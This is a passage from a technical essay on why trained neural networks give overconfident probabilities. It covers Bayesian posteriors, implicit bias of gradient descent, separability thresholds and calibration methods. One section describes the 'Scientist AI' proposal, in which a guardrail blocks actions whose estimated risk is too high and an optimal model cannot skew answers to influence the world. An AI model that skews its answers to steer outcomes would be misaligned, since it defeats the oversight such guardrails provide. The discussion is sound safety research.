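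This finding is consistent with the derivation. If the data come from the prior and the model, T = 1 must be optimal in expectation, and Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on small networks with synthetic data drawn from the prior. So when a cold posterior predicts better on real data, that suggests a fault in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior. They tested the sampling and found little wrong with it. The prior looked worse, because a network with weights drawn from the standard Gaussian typically put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the image. But changing the variance of the prior did not remove the effect, and they did not settle on a cause.

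Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, repeated the test with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that needs much more computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior density. It gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its path in small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for simulation errors. Each step used the gradient over the whole training set, and each CIFAR-10 sample took about 70,000 steps. The full run, on 512 specialised processors, needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

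On CIFAR-10, the 100-category CIFAR-100 and the film reviews, the averaged predictions at T = 1 had higher accuracy and lower test loss than both a single trained network and an average of 50 independently trained ones. On the reviews, T = 1 also gave the best accuracy and loss of the temperatures they tried, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code.

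For some test photographs, the sampled networks alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and near 0. Averaging their predictions gives a probability between these extremes, which can be well calibrated even though each network was overconfident.

The good results did not extend to corrupted images. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and other distortions to the test set, the Bayesian average was the least robust method they compared, and at high intensities a single trained network did better. The derivation does not apply to these images, because it assumes that new inputs and labels come from the process the prior and likelihood describe.

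Lucius Bushnaq objects, in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly. Predictions from separate runs agreed well, but the distributions of some weights differed clearly between runs, as Izmailov and colleagues also report. Bushnaq suspects that the runs spent too little time in large regions of weight space, where the simpler functions lie. Some disagreement between weights is harmless, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. However, runs can agree in their predictions without having sampled each region in the right proportion. Bushnaq also says that the Bayesian average generalised worse than ordinary training, but this is true only for the corrupted images.

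Data augmentation is also only a partial explanation for cold posteriors. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, by Noci and colleagues (2021), shows that curation, data augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect on their own. Curation can matter because dataset builders tend to keep images with clear labels, so each label may be stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats both the prior and approximate sampling as possible causes. A posterior predictive is only as good as its prior and likelihood, and nobody knows how to choose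 these well for neural networks.

### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

Each run of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from a random network, updates it on small random batches of data, and produces one trained network. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether SGD finds each function about as often as its Bayesian posterior probability predicts. They defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set. Its posterior probability is the chance that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits every training label.

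In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process that approximates very wide networks. There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, so the average labelling has a probability of about 10^(−30), but a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian estimate. The two probabilities for each of these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They conclude that the networks generalise mainly because random weights already tend to produce simple functions, and that SGD adds smaller corrections.

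This is good evidence about which labels a network predicts, but weak evidence about its probabilities. The experiment converted every output to a 0 or a 1, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 counted as the same. The main comparison also used squared error. The agreement was looser with cross-entropy, perhaps because the Bayesian estimate needed a further approximation. Also, a posterior that keeps only functions fitting every training label treats the labels as noise-free. In the hospital example, such a posterior would reproduce all 200 recorded deaths, as the memoriser does.

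Even a perfect posterior sampler would not give the Bayes-optimal prediction from a single run. After one head from the drawer of coins, it would put the probability of another head at 3/4 in three-quarters of runs and at 1/4 in the rest, whereas the posterior predictive probability is 5/8. Its expected loss, averaged over runs, would be 0.768, against 0.662 for the posterior predictive.

Later work has weakened the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong version "likely false" for real networks. SGD with suitable added noise would in principle sample correctly, but only after unrealistically long runs, and plain SGD also departs from the posterior on small scales. The paper favours a weaker version, in which the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space and the optimiser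 picks among low-loss weight settings without much bias. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model long training runs as diffusion through a porous material. They find that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, modified by which regions it can reach. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) avoids the Gaussian-process approximation by drawing random networks and keeping those that fit every training label. This gives a cleaner comparison but is practical only for small training sets, because a random labelling matches n binary labels with probability 2^(−n).

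### Two tests with a known answer

For real photographs, nobody knows the correct posterior predictive. On synthetic problems, researchers can choose the prior themselves and sometimes compute the exact answer.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which learn to map a whole dataset to a prediction. Each training step draws a task from the prior, generates a dataset D from the task, and hides some of the labels. The network receives D and an input x, and gradient descent lowers its cross-entropy on the hidden label y. As with any network trained on tasks drawn from a prior, the minimiser of the expected loss is the posterior predictive, provided the network can represent it. Every step uses a fresh dataset, so training targets the expected loss directly, and the network has no fixed set of labels to memorise.

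Müller and colleagues tested this on Gaussian processes, whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its loss approached the optimum as it trained on more synthetic datasets. When the Gaussian process's settings were unknown, so that no exact formula existed, the network came closer to the optimum than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predictions to the posterior over parameters, producing samples similar in quality to those from standard methods.

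The match is imperfect on harder problems. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) compared a transformer with a known Bayesian predictor and found that the approximation got worse with more input dimensions and more components in the prior. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) measured the shortfall by averaging several independently trained networks. Averaging improved the log score by 1.7–3.1% for datasets of the sizes seen in training. It could not have improved the expected log score if the networks already output the exact posterior predictive.

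The problem of finite data returns in a new form when the set of training tasks is fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with squared loss, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean. Each task was a vector w of eight numbers, and the transformer had to predict y = w·x + noise from up to 16 examples. The M training tasks were drawn from a Gaussian distribution and reused throughout training, with new inputs and noise each time.

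Two Bayesian predictors are possible here. One uses the M training vectors as its prior, and estimates w by averaging them with weights proportional to

exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w^(i)·x_j)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. This predictor minimises the training objective. The other uses the full Gaussian distribution as its prior, which gives ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)^(−1) Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the example inputs. It is optimal for new tasks.

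With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the predictor for the finite set and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from that predictor and towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000), more examples of each task brought the transformer closer to the finite-set predictor. Above it, more examples brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the finite-set predictor would have achieved a lower training loss.

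Too little training does not seem to be the explanation. Raventós and colleagues trained smaller transformers, which had a lower threshold, for four times as long, and the threshold did not change. A blurred version of the finite-set predictor, with a small Gaussian around each training vector, also did worse on new tasks than the transformer. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and increasing the size of the smaller transformers raised it.

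The paper's title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian", which is true only relative to the M training tasks. The transformer is close to Bayes-optimal for the distribution those tasks came from, and it gets there by failing to minimise its training objective. Some implicit bias in the architecture or the training must be responsible. The result covers only small transformers trained on linear regression, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to count tasks in natural text.

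### A safety proposal that depends on the Bayesian answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) bases its design for a safer kind of AI on the posterior predictive. This "Scientist AI" would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and its inference machine, a neural network, estimates the probability of an answer averaged over those theories. A theory's prior probability roughly halves for each extra bit needed to state it.

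"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that ordinary training methods, including maximum likelihood, often produce overconfident predictions. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and only one implies that a proposed action will cause harm. A model that puts all its belief in the harmless theory can achieve the same training loss as one that divides its belief between the two, and it may then report a risk near zero. If the theories have equal prior weight, the posterior predictive puts the risk at one half. A guardrail that uses the Scientist AI could then block the action because the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold.

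The safety case also depends on the claim by Bengio and co-authors that globally optimising a Bayesian training objective gives each query a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)". At that optimum, the network cannot give a different answer in order to influence the world. One method they suggest is the generative flow network, which learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a given score. If the score of a theory is its prior times its likelihood, the loss is zero exactly when the network samples from the posterior. Because the training queries can be synthetic, computation, rather than the supply of recorded answers, would limit the accuracy of the approximation.

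This objective avoids the memoriser's problem because its target is a distribution over theories rather than a list of observed labels. But the resulting prediction is optimal only according to the world model. The optimum is unique once the data, the prior and the set of theories are fixed, and a different prior gives a different optimum, as with the single survivor. More computation would bring the network closer to the posterior predictive, but bringing the posterior predictive closer to p(y|x) would require more data or a better prior.

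Bengio and co-authors acknowledge that a trained network will only approximate the global optimum, and their research plan includes handling the resulting errors. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, using networks much smaller than frontier models. The choice of language for measuring a theory's length, which determines the prior, is also an open question.

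## Where does training go if it is never stopped?

Since gradient descent approaches the memoriser without ever reaching it, how overconfident a model becomes depends on how long training runs.

The simplest case is logistic regression with one weight w and one training example, x = 1 with label y = 1. The logit is then w itself, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)). If the steps of gradient descent are very small, w changes almost continuously with a time t equal to the number of steps times the learning rate. This limit is known as gradient flow. It gives

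dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

Multiplying by 1 + e^w and integrating from w = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, e^w is much larger than w, so w grows like ln t. The probability is about 0.990 at t = 100 and 0.9999 at t = 10,000, and the loss is close to 1/t. Each extra nine in the probability takes ten times as long as the one before, but w keeps growing without limit.

With ten copies of the same input, eight labelled 1 and two labelled 0, the average loss gives dw/dt = 0.8 − 1/(1 + e^(−w)). This is zero at w = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, where the probability is 0.8. By t = 100, gradient flow has brought w to within a millionth of ln 4. The model and the algorithm are the same as before, but the weight now settles because two of the labels contradict the other eight.

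Suppose the model in the hospital example had a separate logit for each patient. Every logit would follow the single-example path, rising for survivors and falling for patients who died. Each tenfold increase in training time would add about 0.74 nats to the expected loss on a second set of outcomes.

### Which way the weights grow

Most models use the same weights for every example, so the weights could diverge in many directions. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, the data are separable if some weight vector w makes the margin y_i w·x_i positive for every example i. Doubling such a w doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss, so no finite w is optimal.

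Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes. For any separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size, they proved that

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of gradient descent steps, and ŵ is the shortest vector with y_i ŵ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The length of w therefore grows without bound, like log t, while its direction converges to that of ŵ. This is called the maximum-margin direction because, among all the hyperplanes through the origin that separate the classes, the one perpendicular to ŵ is furthest from its nearest training example. Support vector machines are designed to find this separator, whereas gradient descent converges to it through an implicit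 bias, since the cross-entropy loss has no explicit margin term.

This happens because, when the margins are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). If one example has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 2 when the weight vector w has length 1, the closer example has about 150 times as much weight in the gradient at length 5, and about 22,000 times as much at length 10. Eventually each step is almost entirely a combination of the support vectors, which are the examples with the smallest margin. The sum of these steps grows without limit and the starting point becomes negligible, so the direction of w also becomes a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin problem.

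Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. The support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with label +1, and their mirror images through the origin, with label −1. The solution is ŵ = (1/2, 1/2), so both weights grow like ½ log t. Each support vector then has a margin of about log t, as in the example with one weight, and the other points have larger margins.

The loss shrinks like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the weight vector's direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The theorem also extends to the softmax with several classes, where each class's weight vector grows in proportion to log t.

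### Validation loss and validation error part ways

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and no regularisation. The theorem doesn't cover such a network when all its layers are trained, but the run followed the same pattern.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
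| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the network made fewer mistakes. If nearly all the validation loss came from misclassified images, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 nats to about 13. A loss of 13 nats means the network gave the correct class a probability of roughly two in a million.

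Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they recommend using validation error to decide when to stop. This is reasonable advice for someone who only needs the predicted class, but not for a doctor who needs a survival probability, because the loss is rising as the model's predicted probabilities become less accurate.

With label noise, we can derive the growth of the population loss directly. Let z = w·x be the logit at some input, and let r be the probability that a fresh label there disagrees with the sign of z. The expected loss at that input is

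log(1 + e^(−|z|)) + r|z|

If the true probability is 0.8 everywhere, r is 0.2 where the model favours the likelier label and 0.8 where it doesn't, so the population loss is at least 0.2 times the average size of the logit. Once the direction of w has settled, the average size of the logit grows in proportion to the length of w, and the population loss diverges like log t.

In the example with one weight, suppose the true probability of label 1 is 0.8. The weight passes the correct value, ln 4, at about t = 4.4 and keeps growing. The expected loss on a new label is 0.92 at t = 100 and 1.84 at t = 10,000, compared with 0.500 for the true probability.

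Soudry and colleagues show that the validation loss grows at least in proportion to log t if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example. Label noise guarantees that some fresh examples are misclassified, but this can also happen without noise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that, for Gaussian inputs and noisy labels from a logistic model, the population loss goes to infinity and the mean squared error of the probabilities stays above a positive constant.

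### Deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended much of this to deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in such a three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight.

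Their theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, the loss goes to zero and the length of the parameter vector grows to infinity like (log t)^(1/L). This is slower than in a linear model, but the logits scale with the L-th power of the length, so they still grow without bound, like log t, however deep the network is.

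The result about direction is weaker than in the linear case. Lyu and Li define a normalised margin, the smallest training margin divided by the L-th power of the parameter length, and prove that a smoothed version of it never decreases. Any direction that the parameters approach satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising this margin, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin in a linear model but not in a deep network, where Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent ends with a smaller one. For ReLU networks, the proof requires gradient flow instead of finite steps.

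In tests of the theory on convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, the normalised margin kept rising at a constant learning rate, but very slowly, because the gradient shrinks with the loss. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell drove the training loss below 10^(−800) within 9,000 epochs. Networks with bias terms behaved similarly, although the theorem excludes them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) has since proved convergence to KKT directions for a class of networks that are not exactly homogeneous.

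### Other optimisers

Most large networks are trained with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Muon changes the gradient of each weight matrix so that its singular values are all roughly equal. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that the parameters still diverge, but each optimiser favours a large margin relative to a different measure of the parameters' size. Gradient descent with momentum uses the Euclidean length, Adam uses the largest absolute value of any parameter, and Muon uses the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs assume that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the parameters converges with a positive margin.

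They also leave out the small constant ε, usually 10^(−8), that real implementations of Adam add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that ε eventually changes the direction of a linear model trained on the full dataset at every step. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam approaches the margin that Gronich and Vardi describe. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant, so each update is close to an ordinary gradient step and the direction drifts, extremely slowly, towards the Euclidean maximum margin. With a learning rate that falls like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble ordinary gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))², but reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than the earlier solution's takes a number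 of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε.

Muon has a similar constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that practical Muon, which equalises the singular values only approximately, ends in the same direction as gradient descent in linear classification. This happens because its updates also become proportional to the gradient as the gradient shrinks. The final direction can also depend on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum margin when it uses one example per step, although full-batch Adam without ε does not.

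*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out that results of this kind do not by themselves show that one optimiser generalises better than another. They matter even less for the probabilities on the training set, because any optimiser that drives the loss to zero sends every training margin to infinity, whichever separator it leads to.

### When are noisy data separable?

Noisy labels often make separation impossible. When age is the only input, no cut-off age fits every outcome, because some young patients die and some old ones survive. The classes then overlap, and logistic regression has a finite minimiser. But if there are at least as many features as patients and the patients' feature vectors are linearly independent, we can solve w·x_i = y_i for every patient, so the data are separable however noisy the labels are.

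Separation usually becomes possible well before there are as many features as patients. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, unrelated to the inputs. Thomas Cover showed in the 1960s that hyperplanes through the origin can split n points in general position in p dimensions in

2 Σ_{k=0}^{p−1} C(n−1, k)

ways, where C(n−1, k) is the binomial coefficient. Dividing by the 2^n possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2p it is exactly one half. With 1,000 patients it is about 0.1% for 450 features and 99.9% for 550. So with a little over half as many features as patients, logistic regression can almost always fit pure noise perfectly.

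Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold for labels that do depend on the inputs. They assume Gaussian features and labels drawn from a logistic model, and let n and p grow with p/n fixed. The strength of the signal is γ, the standard deviation of the true logit. If the two classes are equally common, the critical value of p/n is

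h(γ) = min_t E[(tV − Z)₊²]

where (u)₊ means u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Z is a standard Gaussian variable. V is the product of a second, independent standard Gaussian X and a label Y that equals +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γX)) and −1 otherwise. Above the threshold, the probability that the data are separable tends to one. Below it, the probability that a finite minimiser exists tends to one. With no signal, V is itself a standard Gaussian, the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, and the minimum is 1/2, which agrees with Cover.

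The threshold is lower when the inputs predict the labels well, because the true direction then classifies most examples correctly and the spare features only have to fit the exceptions. Unequal classes lower it for a similar reason. When 90% of labels are 1 and the features are irrelevant, the threshold is 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur always found a finite minimiser when p/n was below 0.24 and never when it was above 0.28.

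For the hospital, where every patient has a survival probability of 0.8, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.375, or 375 measurements for 1,000 patients. With substantially more irrelevant Gaussian measurements than that, logistic regression can separate the 200 deaths from the 800 survivals. If gradient descent runs without stopping, the model's predicted survival probabilities approach 0 for the patients who died and 1 for those who survived.

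*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the phase transition to other models with two outcomes and to elliptical input distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. These formulas do not apply directly to neural networks, because neural networks learn their own features. But a network that can fit completely random labels, as AlexNet did, is clearly on the side of the transition where the data are separable.

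### Below the threshold

When the classes overlap, training converges to finite weights and the predictions stay away from 0 and 1, but they can still be badly wrong. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, fitted a logistic model with 800 coefficients to 4,000 examples generated by a model of the same form, whose true logit had variance 5. By textbook theory, five examples per coefficient is fairly safe and the estimates should be nearly unbiased, but the fitted coefficients were centred on 1.499 times their true values.

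The inflation pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. For patients with a true survival probability of 0.8, the fitted logits are centred on 1.499 × ln 4 = 2.08, or a probability of 0.89. Random errors in the 800 coefficients spread the logits around this centre with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so about two-thirds of these patients would get a prediction between 0.49 and 0.985.

With ten examples per coefficient, the inflation factor falls to 1.168, and it tends to 1 as p/n goes to zero. It grows without limit as p/n rises towards the threshold for separability. The bias below the threshold and the divergence above it have the same cause. Spare coefficients fit some of the noise, which makes the training examples look more separable than they are, so larger weights lower the empirical loss.

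In principle, we can correct the average inflation by dividing the estimates by the inflation factor, but that factor depends on the unknown signal strength. Sur and Candès estimate the signal strength by fitting smaller and smaller subsamples until the data become separable, then reading it off the threshold curve. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that Sur and Candès's corrections apply only where a finite estimate exists.

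*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) examines how the bias affects calibration. The calibration gap is a predicted probability q minus the frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive this prediction, so a positive gap for q above 0.5 means overconfidence. For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, a correct model and d features, the paper proves that the gap is positive for every q between 0.5 and 1 when n and d grow together at a small fixed ratio d/n. For small ratios the gap is approximately C_q · d/n, where C_q is a positive constant that depends on q and the signal strength. Doubling the data roughly halves the gap but leaves it positive. Classical theory, which holds d fixed while n grows, does not reveal this overconfidence because it predicts errors that are equally likely to go either way.

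The gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency has two causes. The fitted weight vector is too long and points in a slightly wrong direction, so the true logits are closer to zero on average than the fitted ones. The true logits also vary among inputs with the same prediction, and because the sigmoid curve bends downwards above one half, averaging over this variation usually lowers the frequency further. With Sur and Candès's values for five examples per coefficient, Bai and colleagues' formula implies that a prediction of 0.9 comes true only about 69% of the time.

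Bai and colleagues also asked whether a correct model is always overconfident. They replaced the sigmoid with other increasing, symmetric curves, each with a matching convex loss. For small d/n, the model is overconfident at any prediction above one half where the curve bends downwards. Underconfidence is possible where the curve bends upwards strongly enough, provided upward bending also outweighs downward bending on average over the true logits. The model cannot be underconfident at every prediction above one half, because a curve that rises towards 1 must bend downwards somewhere.

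They constructed a curve that meets these conditions, but in simulations it produced underconfidence only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. The matching loss for this curve is also not cross-entropy. With the sigmoid and cross-entropy, their theorem rules out underconfidence when d/n is small.

To test the result on real images, Bai and colleagues fitted a multi-class logistic regression to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes, each with 3,072 features, and found that it was overconfident on the test set. They then drew new labels at random from the fitted model, so that a logistic regression could match the true probabilities exactly. When they fitted the model again to these labels, it was even more overconfident.

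## Why can a network classify well while its probabilities are wrong?

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, but its cross-entropy depends on how much probability the correct label gets. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so accuracy stays the same, but with two labels a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.999999. Gradient descent on separable data enlarges the logits in a similar way, so it can make the probabilities badly wrong without reducing accuracy.

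Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, compares four predictions for an example with two possible labels.

| Probability of the correct label | Classified correctly? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.01 |
| 0.51 | yes | 0.67 |
| 0.49 | no | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | no | 4.6 |

With two classes, an example is classified correctly if the model gives its correct label a probability of 0.51 and incorrectly if it gives 0.49, though the loss is nearly the same. Lowering the probability from 0.49 to 0.01 makes the loss more than six times as large without changing the classification. Loss and accuracy can therefore rise together. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on eight test examples and 0.49 on two. Its accuracy is 80% and its average loss is 0.15. If further training raises the probability to 0.51 on one of the two misclassified examples and lowers it to 0.01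 on the other, accuracy rises to 90% and average loss to 0.54.

Lopez-Paz also argues that when training labels are noisy, minimising cross-entropy makes a network spread probability over all the observed outcomes. This is true only when the same input recurs with different labels, or when the network is too limited to distinguish the examples.

### Faces with known risks

In their experiment with face photographs, Liu and colleagues knew the true probabilities, so they could measure the error in the predicted probabilities directly. They trained an 18-layer network on 16,641 photographs and compared its predictions with the true risks of 2,329 other people. In their "linear" scenario, a person's risk of having the disease is their age divided by 100, so a 60-year-old has a risk of 0.6.

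When the labels were redrawn at every epoch, the predicted risks in this scenario had a root-mean-square (RMS) error of 0.107. With one fixed set of labels, the predictions eventually collapsed to 0 or 1, even for people the network had not trained on. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss prevented the collapse, but the RMS error was still 0.205.

The early-stopped predictions were roughly calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap across bins between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. Across five scenarios, the ECE was between 3% and 12% with early stopping, and between 3% and 6% with redrawn labels. With 15 bins of about 155 people each, even the true probabilities would typically have an ECE of about 3%, because the labels vary by chance.

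The early-stopped network was roughly calibrated, but its estimates were still poor. The published scores imply that the ages in the test set have a standard deviation of about 20 years. In the linear scenario, predicting the average risk for everyone would therefore also give an RMS error of about 0.2, so by this measure using the faces barely improved the network's estimates.

Liu and colleagues found that the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and label, tracks the true error much better than the ECE does. For labels of 0 or 1, it splits in the same way as cross-entropy:

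E[(q − y)²] = E[(q − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

The last term is label noise, which does not depend on the model. So on enough fresh data, the model with the lower Brier score also has the lower squared error relative to the true probabilities, even though nobody has observed them.

### Improvement before memorisation

Liu and colleagues proved that logistic regression goes through the same two stages. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, labels drawn from a logistic model, a random starting point, and a fixed ratio of features to examples as both grow. Early in training, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities falls at every step. Later, if the ratio is above a threshold, the predictions for almost every possible input tend to 0 or 1.

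The proof of the collapse combines two earlier results. Above Candès and Sur's threshold the data are separable, so by Soudry and colleagues' theorem the weights grow without limit in the maximum-margin direction. The logit w·x therefore goes to plus or minus infinity for every x that is not on the separating hyperplane, whether or not it was in the training data.

The proof shows that when the dataset is large, the error in the probabilities starts to fall from the random starting point. Its second derivative is bounded, so it keeps falling for some time, and gradient descent with small steps stays close to this smooth path. The theorem does not guarantee that the probabilities ever become accurate.

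Liu and colleagues simulated data for 500 patients with 500 features each, only one of which affected the label. During training, the predictions moved towards the true probabilities and then collapsed. When they redrew the labels at every step, the predictions converged to the true probabilities.

### Calibrating during training

Liu and colleagues proposed Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE) as a way to continue training past the early-stopping point. It starts from the early-stopped network and alternates between ordinary cross-entropy on the recorded labels and cross-entropy against the frequency of the event among training examples with similar predictions. If a patient who died had a predicted survival probability of 0.7, and 68% of patients with predictions near 0.7 survived, the second loss uses a target of 0.68 for this patient instead of 0. One version of CaPE computes these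 frequencies by grouping predictions into bins, and another uses a weighted average over the examples with the nearest predictions.

The table gives the RMS error of the predicted probabilities on the test photographs, calculated from the published squared errors.

| How the risk depends on age | Labels redrawn every epoch | Early stopping | CaPE (weighted average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: age/100 | 0.107 | 0.205 | 0.132 |
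| Sigmoid: mostly near 0 or 1 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.227 |
| Centred: 0.35 + age/300 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Skewed: age/250 | 0.047 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Discrete: five steps from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.136 |

CaPE did better than early stopping in every scenario, but much better only in the linear one. There, averaging five separately trained networks did almost as well as CaPE, with an error of 0.138.

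A network that memorised the training data would minimise both of CaPE's losses. It would give a survival probability near 1 to everyone recorded as surviving and near 0 to everyone else, so its predictions would also be calibrated on that data. Since memorising is still a minimum, CaPE must work by changing the path that training takes from the early-stopped network. When Liu and colleagues used the calibration loss from the beginning, the results were worse, because the network's first predictions are essentially random and so are the groups based on them.

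They also tested CaPE on three real problems:

- **Rain:** The network saw three radar maps of Germany from the past 30 minutes and predicted whether average rainfall would be higher an hour later. CaPE lowered the Brier score from 0.206 with early stopping to 0.184, and the ECE from 10.9% to 5.1%.
- **Car crashes:** The network saw 0.3 seconds of dashcam video and predicted whether a collision would follow within about two seconds. The Brier score fell from 0.086 to 0.081. A constant prediction of the collision rate in the test set would score 0.137.
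- **Cancer survival:** The network predicted five-year survival from microscope slides of lung tumours. The Brier score fell from 0.240 to 0.232 on 158 test slides.

The cancer result is weak evidence that the network learned anything useful about individual patients. Of the 1,009 patients in the whole dataset, 352 died within five years. If the test slides had the same proportion of deaths, predicting a 65% chance of survival for every patient would score 0.227, better than every method in the comparison. The test slides came from different institutions, so their survival rate may have differed.

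### Image classifiers

Large networks can memorise arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one of the ten categories chosen at random. A version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on these labels and 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues didn't retune the training settings for either experiment, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

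Experiments with random labels are usually about accuracy, but they also show how far predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. When CIFAR-10 images are given random labels, the true probability of each category is 0.1 for every image, and predicting this gives a loss of 2.303. Some of the networks trained on these labels reached a training loss of almost zero, which requires giving the recorded label a probability near 1.

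Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide. Each example gets a hidden unit that switches on just before its position, and the output weights can then be solved for one at a time along the line.

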